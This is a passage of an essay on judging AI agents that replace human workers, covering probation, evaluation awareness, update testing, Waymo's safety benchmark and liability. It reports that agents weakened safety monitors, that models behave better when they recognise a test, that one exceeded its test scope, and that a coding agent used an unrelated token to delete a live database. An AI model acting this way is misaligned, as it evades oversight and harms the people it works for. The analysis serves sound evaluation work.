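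As with windshield and injury claims, the average depends on the mix of tasks. If researchers gave agents only the last two kinds of work, and monitoring went from a fifth of the tasks to four-fifths, the average would rise from 36% to 68% even if the agents hadn't improved. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the doubling from 23% to 46% may partly reflect researchers getting better at choosing tasks for the agents.

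An employer with a record like this could give the agent the monitoring and leave the serving code to people. It would first need to know what happened in the other 21% of monitoring tasks. An agent that asks for help when a training run looks odd is acting as a good new employee would, while one that overlooks the problem could waste weeks of computing time. A probation record should list these outcomes separately, because a count of tasks completed without help treats them the same.

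The percentages also cover only the tasks that someone thought to delegate. In September, Fortune (2026) quoted OpenAI as saying that people still set its research priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that researchers criticized the agents' judgment and complained of "AI slop." The same researchers still valued the agents highly. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months' access to the best agents. Evidently, an agent can be very valuable as an assistant before anyone would trust it with the role.

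A high completion rate can also hide harm done along the way. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior. An agent could do that and still finish its assigned task.

### When the agent can tell that it is being tested

The bank's new employees knew when their probation ended. An agent may be able to tell whether it is being tested from its instructions or from details that look invented. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Both did better when the transcript showed an agent using tools than when it showed a chat.

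A model that can recognize a test when asked won't necessarily consider the possibility while working, or act differently if it does. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports that in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit, the model wrote that it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with such remarks, misbehavior increased somewhat in some of the tests. So at least part of the model's good conduct seems to have depended on recognizing the test.

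The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately allowed internet access when it tested the cybersecurity skills of Claude Mythos 5, and the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organizations. With so few runs, the true rate under those conditions could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%.

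Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. The improvement may come from better training, or the newer models may be better at recognizing when they are being tested. Running more of the same tests wouldn't settle the question, because the models would be expected to behave well in either case.

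The rule of three gives a rough idea of how much evidence is lost. Assume the worst case, in which the agent always behaves well when it recognizes a test. Only the cases it doesn't recognize then count:

upper confidence bound ≈ 3 / (clean cases × share not recognized)

If an agent handles 1,000 test cases without failure and recognizes none of them as tests, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.3% at 95% confidence. If it recognizes 90% of them, only 100 cases count and the bound rises to about 3%. If it recognizes all of them, the cases provide no evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested.

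Real work is much harder to mistake for a test, because it involves real customers, real money and untidy files. In OpenAI's replay study, GPT-5.2 recognized almost every conventional test but took only 5.4% of real conversations for tests. At that rate, about 946 of 1,000 clean cases would still count as evidence, because the agent would not have taken them for tests. Probation and the later stages of a rollout should therefore suffer less from evaluation awareness than other ways of gathering evidence.

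But an agent can recognize that its work is real and also that someone is checking it. If its instructions mention a trial period, or a reviewer comments on every claim, it has the same information the bank's employees had. The insurer should leave the probation out of the instructions and audit claims without the agent's knowledge. It could also borrow OpenAI's method by mixing transcripts from the probation with transcripts of ordinary work, showing them to the model in fresh sessions, and asking which came from a trial. If the model did no better than chance, that would be reassuring, though it might notice things on the job that it doesn't report when asked.

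### What an outside reviewer could conclude

An employer can't investigate most of this alone, so it may rely on someone who has reviewed the developer's evidence. One example is evidence about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the previous rating was "very low." Anthropic listed as one limitation that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, might be more common than the company believed.

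Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that rating for the evaluation nonprofit METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than the safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

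An employer should ask whether its probation period would have produced different results had the agent been worse. A conclusion that rests on the agent's limited capability also won't hold for long, because the next model will probably be more capable.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report, so they could judge the company's argument but not repeat its tests. Examples missing from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

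In November, METR published two more reviews, based on much more access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers had to take more on trust. An employer reading any such review should find out what the reviewers saw and what the developer could remove.

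### What an update does to the evidence

Claudius ran on three models in less than a year. An insurer may likewise finish a three-month probation and find that its vendor has already replaced the agent it tested. Strictly, changing the model or any other part of the configuration that Zhu and Cai describe creates a new candidate, but different changes call for different tests. A new model may make better or worse decisions with the same tools, while a new payment tool lets the same model make mistakes that cost money. The agent's stored notes are also part of the configuration, so after three months of work it is not quite the agent that started, and a fresh copy in another office would lack what it has learned.

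Even a small chance that an update introduces a serious fault can outweigh years of good results. Suppose an agent has handled 375,000 claims without a severe failure, but its next update has a 2% chance of adding a fault that causes 1,000 severe failures per million claims. That chance adds 20 per million to the expected failure rate, two and a half times the insurer's limit of 8 per million. If the vendor updates the agent every month, each version handles only about 4,200 of the office's claims. Even with no failures, that is too few to bring the upper confidence bound below about 720 per million.

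The insurer can respond to an update in three main ways.

| Approach | What happens after a change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full retesting | The agent repeats every test, including probation | The next update may arrive before the tests end |
| Regression tests | The new version decides old cases with known answers | They miss new kinds of error and most of the role beyond its tasks |
| Pre-agreed limits | A change goes live if it is of an approved kind and passes set tests | The plan may not foresee how a change can do harm |

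A regression test should compare the two versions case by case, because equal error totals can hide changes. If the old and new versions each get 20 of 2,000 stored claims wrong, but not any of the same claims, the new version has fixed 20 errors and introduced 20 others, perhaps on injury claims that the old one handled well. The comparison can also detect small declines. If the new version gets 25 claims wrong that the old one got right and fixes only 5, the chance of so lopsided a result from two equally good versions is less than 1 in 1,000. The insurer should first run the old version twice, because an agent can change some decisions between runs without any update.

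The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses pre-agreed limits for medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer normally needs new clearance or approval for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a law passed in 2022, the agency can instead authorize a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance, the manufacturer describes each planned change, sets out how it will develop and test the change and what results the change must achieve, and assesses the benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. The changes must be specific enough to test, and the device must generally keep its intended use.

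A plan for the claims agent might cover a new list of repair prices, clearer letters to customers and small corrections to its instructions. Each change would have to pass the regression test, with no errors on a set of cases where a mistake could cause severe harm. A higher payment limit or a new kind of claim would fall outside the plan and go back through the staged rollout.

The FDA's approach works poorly when the underlying model is replaced. A device maker can say in advance what it intends to change, but an insurer that rents a general-purpose model may learn only that a new one is available. The new model could differ in every kind of decision at once, so the insurer should treat it as a new candidate. The insurer can still save time by running the new version in shadow deployment while the old one keeps the role, then giving the new one a shorter probation on the desk. This requires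 a contract that obliges the vendor to keep the old version running until the new one has passed.

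## Comparing the agent's record with the human record

After an agent has held a role for some months, an employer can compare its mistakes with those of the people who held it before. The result depends on which people the employer chooses. Suppose an insurer had twenty claims handlers. Two were careless and got 120 of every 1,000 claims wrong, while the other eighteen averaged 20. The agent that replaced them gets 25 wrong. The table compares the agent's error rate with five standards, using invented figures.

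| Human standard | Wrong decisions per 1,000 claims | The agent, with 25, is |
|---|---|---|
| The average of all twenty handlers | 30 | Better |
| The particular handler it replaces, if she was one of the careless two | 120 | Much better |
| A careful and competent handler | 20 | Worse |
| The best handler on the desk | 12 | Much worse |
| A handler who reviews the agent's decisions and catches 60% of its errors | 10 | Much worse |

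The agent makes fewer errors than the desk's average but more than a typical handler, because two careless handlers out of the twenty made 40% of the mistakes and raised the average. If the insurer would otherwise have kept all twenty, the average is the right standard, since it describes the service customers would have had. But the insurer could also have retrained the two careless handlers, and bringing them up to their colleagues' level would have reduced errors more than the agent did.

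One person's record is usually too short to show whether the agent is worse than that person was. If a handler got 20 of her last 1,000 claims wrong, for example, her true error rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 31 per 1,000. The insurer's best handler is a realistic standard only for the few cases it could actually send her, such as suspected arson, because she can settle only about 20 claims a day.

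Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government's safety principles to aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers." This standard describes how people ought to drive, so it excludes drunk and distracted drivers and is higher than the human average. Nobody counts the crashes and miles of careful drivers separately, so a regulator has to estimate their record.

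The last row of the table is often the real alternative to a full handover. At the $3 a check used earlier, reviewing 1,000 claims costs $3,000 and prevents 15 errors, or $200 per error. An ordinary error also costs $200 in the earlier example, so review saves money only if it also prevents some severe errors. The insurer has to measure how the person and agent perform together, because people can also make an agent's decisions worse. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone.

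### How much safer the public wants machines to be

Surveys suggest that the public won't be satisfied with an AI agent that only matches the human record. For *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk, from human drivers for some respondents and from self-driving cars for others. From the difference between the two groups' answers, the researchers estimated that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human drivers for people to tolerate them equally. Half the respondents hoped for a traffic risk about a hundredth of today's.

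Part of the reason is that people overrate themselves. Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan ran three studies with 4,566 people for *How safe is safe enough?* (2021). They found that believing they drive better than average makes people demand extremely safe self-driving cars. Someone who believes this sees no gain in a car that only beats the average. Policyholders don't settle their own claims, so this belief should matter less in an insurance office. The studies also found a general aversion to algorithms, which could matter there.

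Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of US state road safety officials, complains in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect self-driving cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the human record. He has a point, though some extra caution is reasonable when one fault can affect every copy of an agent. An employer should treat these surveys as evidence of what customers will put up with, but not of which standard would leave them best off.

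### How Waymo builds its human benchmark

The fullest comparison of a machine's record with a human one comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area without a human driver.

Waymo has to report far smaller incidents than human drivers do, so comparing crashes per mile would mislead. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Police never hear about 60% of human drivers' crashes that only damage property, or about 32% of those that injure someone. Waymo therefore compares only more serious crashes, those with a reported injury, an airbag deployment, or a serious injury or death.

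Waymo calculates the human crash rate from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, which excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since dense areas have more crashes. The adjusted human rate is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix. If Waymo had compared its San Francisco cars with the Phoenix rate, the calculated reduction in injury crashes would have been 66% instead of 90%.

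Correcting for unreported crashes raises Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes from about 74% to 82%. If 32% of injury crashes go unreported, police records contain 68% of the true number, so Waymo divides the recorded human rate by 0.68. The correction uses a national estimate, but reporting rates may differ between cities. Waymo makes no such correction for airbags or serious injuries, so those comparisons probably favor the human drivers slightly.

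The unit of counting can change the result of a comparison. When two human drivers collide, the police record one crash but two crashed vehicles. Nationally, the rate is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo counts its own crashed vehicles, so it has to compare them with the second figure. An employer can mismatch units too, by comparing an agent's errors per decision with a handler's errors per claim, when one claim may take several decisions.

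### What Waymo's record shows

The expected numbers in the table are what average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The last column is calculated from the counts and treats the human rate as exactly known.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with a reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
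| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

There are so few serious crashes that a single missing record would change the result. Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case as unknown if it can't get the report in time. One more serious crash would lower the reduction from 95% to 93%.

Waymo's own researchers wrote the main papers behind this method, and those papers were peer reviewed. The crash reports are public, but only Waymo knows its mileage, and no law requires it to publish the figure.

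The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of 736 crashes involving self-driving cars from several companies and judged that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported 22% of them to the police. Their method accounts for differences in reporting without assuming how many crashes people leave unreported. Over about 50 million driverless miles through 2024, Waymo's cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68% (95% range: 60% to 75%). The check isn't fully independent, because the institute relied on Waymo's mileage figures and Waymo's website quotes an IIHS executive under the heading of research partners.

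The two analyses give very different human crash rates for San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues put the rate at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, less than a fifth of Waymo's estimate. The correction for unreported crashes explains only a factor of 1.5. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, since the institute used the whole urban area and Waymo gave more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive. Waymo's present crash rate would be only about half the lower human rate, but that comparison would be unfair to Waymo because its count includes injuries too minor for a police report. The cars do better than human drivers in both analyses, but an agent with a smaller advantage could pass or fail depending only on the area used to calculate the human rate.

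Waymo's advantage also depends on which drivers it is compared with. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites insurance data in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. Professional drivers may be a harder test. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared Waymo's first million or so driverless miles in San Francisco with human-driven Uber rides there. Waymo had 14.1 crashes per million miles and the Uber drivers had 15.5, a difference that could easily be chance. Cruise, a rival company, had about 60, so one company's good record is not evidence that another's cars are safe.

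Waymo has long accepted that the average driver is an easy standard. In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), it aimed for a benchmark based on a "nominal safe driver." It lacks the mileage data to calculate such a driver's crash rate, but it can simulate the driver. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2022), John Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes and replaced the driver who had to react with a model of an alert driver. The model driver avoided 62.5% of the crashes, and Waymo's software avoided 75%. This lead is much smaller than Waymo's lead over the average driver. Even so, if careful drivers had half the average rate of injury crashes, Waymo's rate would still be 64% lower than theirs.

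### Deaths, empty cars and other objections

Nobody can yet say whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do. Zipper reports in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (2026) that by January 2026 the cars had been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, though they weren't directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman, a road safety researcher at Berkeley, told him that this death rate is higher than that of American drivers, who average about 80 million miles per death. But two crashes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 15% of the human rate to four and a half times it. Waymo's mileage has since come close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be enough, but their figure applies only to a fleet without a single death. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon, says in The New Republic's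 *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that it will take a billion miles. Waymo agrees that it has driven too few miles to judge deaths separately.

A robotaxi also has no driver to injure, and often no passenger. About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues analyzed were empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that, across all operators, someone was hurt in 66% of the human drivers' crashes and 28% of the driverless cars', or 44% when the driverless car had a passenger. Empty cars therefore explain about 42% of the gap in how often a crash injures someone, but they don't explain why Waymo's cars crash less. Airbag deployments are a better measure here because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and deployments fell as much as injuries did.

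Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics center at George Mason University, objects that safety figures mean little without knowing how much help the cars get from remote staff. Waymo told Zipper that an outside auditor had found its remote assistance in line with industry practice, but that doesn't show how often staff help. The safety record reflects the work of both the cars and the staff, so a company that copied only the software shouldn't expect the same result.

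Koopman would also "reset the odometer" after each major software update. Waymo pools the miles from all its versions because splitting them would leave too few crashes for a comparison. The pooled record is therefore better evidence about how Waymo approves new versions than about the version on the road today.

Other drivers also affect the record. Of Waymo's 183 injury crashes, 88 were rear-end collisions, only 48% fewer than human drivers would have had. According to Teoh and colleagues, Waymo's cars very rarely hit the vehicle in front, so in most of these crashes someone else probably hit the Waymo. An office agent can likewise do its work well and still be involved in mistakes that begin with a customer or supplier.

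Waymo's crash statistics don't reflect its biggest recent setback, California's ban on its driverless cars from state freeways. Waymo began offering public rides on freeways in November 2025. On November 5, 2026, three of its cars drove into an active construction zone on Highway 101 south of San Francisco, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) quotes the state's motor vehicle department as calling the driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard," because similar incursions had happened in May. Waymo replied that the construction zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

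The freeway ban took effect on November 11, though Waymo's cars still carry passengers on California's other streets. Before returning to freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes, as Paoletto reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). The regulator was right not to wait for a crash. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets, so its excellent record there is weak evidence of how its cars handle roadworks on a freeway, and a count of crashes leaves out near misses that might have warned of a crash.

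### Commonwealth Bank and Klarna

Office handovers have produced far less evidence than this. In July 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. According to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*, the staff union replied that calls were rising and the bank was offering overtime and having team leaders answer the phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal.

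In August, the bank admitted to Information Age that it had been wrong to declare the jobs redundant. HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs* quotes the bank as saying its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations." The bank let the 45 workers keep their jobs, move to other roles or leave, and The Market Online reports that it began reviewing its internal processes.

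Even if the bank's figure was right, it was weak support for the cuts. If a worker answers 40 calls a day, 2,000 calls a week is the work of ten people, not 45. The number of calls also doesn't show whether the bot solved anyone's problem. Some customers may hang up on a bot and never call again, which looks like success, while others may call three times about the same bill. The bank needed to know how many customers had their problems solved, and how that compared with the months before the bot.

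Klarna, a Swedish payments company, started with better evidence. In February 2024, it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time staff. Klarna also reported that customers were as satisfied as they were with people, repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%, and chats took less than 2 minutes instead of 11. But in May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began hiring people again so that customers could always reach a person.

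Customer satisfaction can fall even when the assistant's score equals the human agents' average. The assistant may have handled the easier questions, and human agents probably scored above their average on those. Klarna's announcement didn't break down its results by type of question, so readers couldn't check for this.

Klarna found that some customers needed a person, but it kept using the assistant. In November 2025, it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time staff and had saved $60 million. Such a finding is a reason to limit a handover, but not necessarily to cancel it.

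A third case turned out well, and its evidence is much stronger. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. The agent's interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work, and 17% more people still in the job after 30 days. The last two figures are nearly equal, so the additional hires seem to have stayed about as reliably as the others. Applicants rated the two kinds of interview similarly.

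The recruiting firm can tell what its handover achieved because human recruiters were interviewing similar applicants at the same time. Professional recruiters had predicted that the agent would do worse. However, a month in the job is weak evidence of how well someone works, and the agent took over only the interviews.

### Measuring people before they leave

Driving is unusual in having a human record at all, even one that omits a third of injury crashes. Most offices count the cases each person closes but learn about mistakes only when somebody complains. Agents leave complete logs, and nervous managers read them closely. If customers appeal one wrong decision in four, a handler who makes 30 errors per 1,000 claims appears to make 7 or 8. If an agent makes 25 errors per 1,000 claims and an auditor finds them all, it would appear to make about three times as many errors as the handler,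 although it makes fewer.

The insurer can avoid this by having the same people judge random samples from both records, by the same rules and without knowing who decided each claim. The human sample should come from before anyone mentioned an agent, because handlers who fear for their jobs may work differently. It should cover a full year if possible, so that it includes the storm season. Old files won't show what a handler noticed and passed on to others, so someone should record that for a few months while she is still there.

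The sample has to be larger than most managers would expect. If people get 3% of claims wrong and the agent gets 1.5% wrong, the insurer needs about 1,500 checked claims from each side to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. One handler settles that many in 75 working days. If the agent gets 2.5% wrong, the insurer needs about 17,000 from each. An insurer that has kept no usable files can't collect the human half of the sample after the handlers have gone. Comparing the agent with any handlers who remain would be unfair, since they usually get the cases the agent couldn't handle.

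An employer that loses the people also loses the means to reverse its decision. Commonwealth Bank could undo its mistake within weeks because it could still offer the 45 workers their own jobs, whereas Klarna had to recruit.

Keeping a few people on as a reserve helps only if they continue to do the work. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined colonoscopies at four Polish centers. Before the centers introduced an AI system that points out suspicious growths, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients. Afterward, the rate in colonoscopies done without the system was 22.4%. The study didn't assign patients at random, so a change in patients or workload may explain some of the fall.

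Some skills last longer than others without practice. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with the automation switched off. Most could still control the aircraft well by hand, but they had more trouble keeping track of where they were, working out the next step and recognizing a failed instrument. Similarly, a former claims handler might remember how to issue a payment but no longer notice that three estimates from one garage look alike. If handlers keep settling a random tenth of the claims, the insurer can check for this loss by comparing their error rate with the one it measured before the handover.

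## Who answers for mistakes

A claims handler who wrongly refuses to pay for storm damage has to answer for it. An agent that refuses the same claim has no job to lose and no money to pay with, so nobody will answer for the refusal unless someone else is held responsible.

### What a person's answerability does

A claims handler has to answer for mistakes and so has a reason to be careful that an agent lacks. The agent's owner also has a reason to be careful if mistakes cost the owner money, but the owner puts that care into testing, instructions and monitoring, not into individual claims.

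A handler can also explain what she did. An agent will readily write an explanation too, but it may not describe how the agent reached its decision. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose correct answer was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. The owner can more usefully offer a log of what the agent read and did, and a person with the authority to decide the claim again.

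Replacing a human handler with an AI agent changes compensation less than one might expect. The law generally makes employers pay for their employees' carelessness at work, so a careless handler rarely pays the customer herself. The insurer can keep paying after the handover.

Finally, a person can lose permission to do the work. When a medical board withdraws a doctor's license, she can't repeat her mistake at another hospital. A hospital can remove an agent too, but identical copies will keep working elsewhere unless the vendor or a regulator stops them. An agent's owner also can't provide a person who was present when the decision was made and feels responsible for it.

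### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can fairly answer for what such a machine does. The classic argument comes from Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004). It runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose differently.
2. The manual of an ordinary machine passes control from the maker to the operator. The operator answers for a machine that works as described, and the maker answers for one that doesn't.
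3. Nobody writes a learning machine's rules line by line or can read them inside it, and the machine may keep changing them while in use.
4. Neither the maker nor the operator can therefore predict what it will do in a particular case. Often nobody can supervise it either, because it works too fast, has more information than a person, or does the work precisely because no expert was available.
5. Society won't give up these machines, because simpler ones can't do the work.

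Matthias concludes that for a growing class of harms, it would be unjust to blame either the maker or the operator. In one of his examples, an elevator that learns from traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted the wait, and nobody in the building chose it.

The third premise is only partly true of today's agents. Most don't retrain themselves on the job, and an insurer can often keep the model's version and instructions unchanged. But the insurer can't read the model's rules or foresee every decision, so the argument still holds.

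The best reply is that the deployer knowingly accepted the risk. The agent made the wrong decision, but the deployer chose to use it, gave it authority and kept the savings. Matthias anticipates part of this reply. He allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling an elevator without warning of its dangers, and he says that society as a whole accepts some risky technology for its benefits. He also denies that statistics help, because knowing that 97% of elevators work almost perfectly doesn't rule out an error.

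He is right that a failure rate can't identify which claim will go wrong, but the deployer can use it to estimate how many will. An insurer that accepts a known rate of severe failures can't call one unforeseeable when it happens. "Society" also poorly describes who accepted the risk, since the insurer chose to accept it and the customer may never have heard of it.

Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, but separating them closes much of the responsibility gap. If an agent was carefully tested, there may be nobody who deserves blame for a particular error, but that doesn't mean nobody should pay for the harm it caused.

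### The person who takes the blame

Organizations can also hold the wrong person responsible. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares a human operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. An operator becomes a moral crumple zone when people blame her for a failure she had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to take over. Two of the three had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. One pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it, and neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. News reports focused on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus already knew that the sensors could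 ice up and had begun replacing them on other aircraft.

The operator may still deserve some of the blame. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking down. Uber's software had misclassified the pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's own emergency braking. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had failed at her job, but Uber had designed it so that she mostly watched a car drive itself.

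Elish also gives a counterexample. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, but the technicians largely escaped blame. They could not have known that it had malfunctioned, and investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the press noticed. Her cases show that crumple zones occur but not how often, and they concern public blame more than legal liability.

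Handing roles to AI agents creates many jobs in which a person could be blamed for mistakes they had no time to catch. A handler who releases 400 payments in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. If reading a file properly takes five minutes, she has time to read only 96 of them. She still signs off on the other 304, and if one is fraudulent, the log will record that a human approved it.

Before relying on a person to catch an agent's mistakes, an employer should check that she has the information, time and authority to reject its decisions. It should also measure what share of errors she catches at the pace her quota requires, since attention fades when an agent is usually right. If she catches 60% of the errors planted to test her, the employer has chosen a process that lets 40% through. The manager who set the quota, not the reviewer, should answer for the errors she misses.

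### When a company's chatbot is wrong

Courts have so far been unsympathetic to companies that blame their software. The best-known decision is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt booked flights after a grandmother's death, relying on a statement from the airline's chatbot that customers could claim a reduced fare up to 90 days after buying a ticket. Air Canada didn't allow claims after travel.

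Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website. It saw no reason why a customer should have to check one page against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

The Air Canada chatbot case is weaker support than its fame suggests for holding companies automatically liable for their AI agents' mistakes. The tribunal found that Air Canada had been negligent, and the airline had offered no information about how its chatbot worked. A company with good test records might have had a better defense. The decision also comes from a small-claims tribunal, which doesn't bind other courts, and it concerns a wrong statement rather than an action.

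In May 2026, Germany's Higher Regional Court of Hamm looked more closely at the technology in a case about a beauty clinic's chatbot. The consumer organization Verbraucherzentrale NRW has published the ruling. The chatbot had told a user that the clinic's two directors were specialists in plastic surgery, which they were not. The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that nobody could tell what had caused the answer, and that an outside firm had trained it only on accurate material.

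The court rejected these defenses because the clinic had decided to use the chatbot and could limit its answers. As proof, it cited how easily the clinic had got the chatbot reprogrammed after the complaint. This reasoning resembles the reply to Matthias, since control over the tool was enough to make the clinic responsible even though nobody controlled the particular answer. The court allowed an appeal.

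Another German court held Google liable in June for false answers in its AI search summaries. The court rejected the defense that users could check the answers themselves, according to Schneier's *AI and Liability* (2026). In *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), DLA Piper sees signs that courts are in effect making companies strictly liable for what their chatbots tell customers, though it found no similar US decision.

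### US law when an agent acts

Since January 2026, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or point to someone else's share of the fault.

Fault for an agent's mistake is often shared. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a coding agent at PocketOS, a small software company, that ran into a credential problem in April 2026. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the company's live database. A court could ask why the agent could reach the token, why the token allowed deletion, and why the agent used it, and these questions concern different companies.

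US courts have also begun to decide whether an AI agent's actions legally count as its user's or its developer's. Amazon sued Perplexity under the federal anti-hacking law over a browser assistant that can shop for users. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains why the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted an injunction against Perplexity in August. The law punishes "whoever" gains unauthorized access, and the court took that to mean a person. It reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's site, because the user's own browser contacted the site and the assistant was only a tool.

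The court said it was not creating a new legal regime for agents, and a different technical design might lead to a different result. Its reasoning still matters to employers because a company that sends out an agent may count as the user. The anti-hacking law also requires intent, and Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports law firms' view that no court has yet considered how to establish it when a program rather than a person causes an intrusion.

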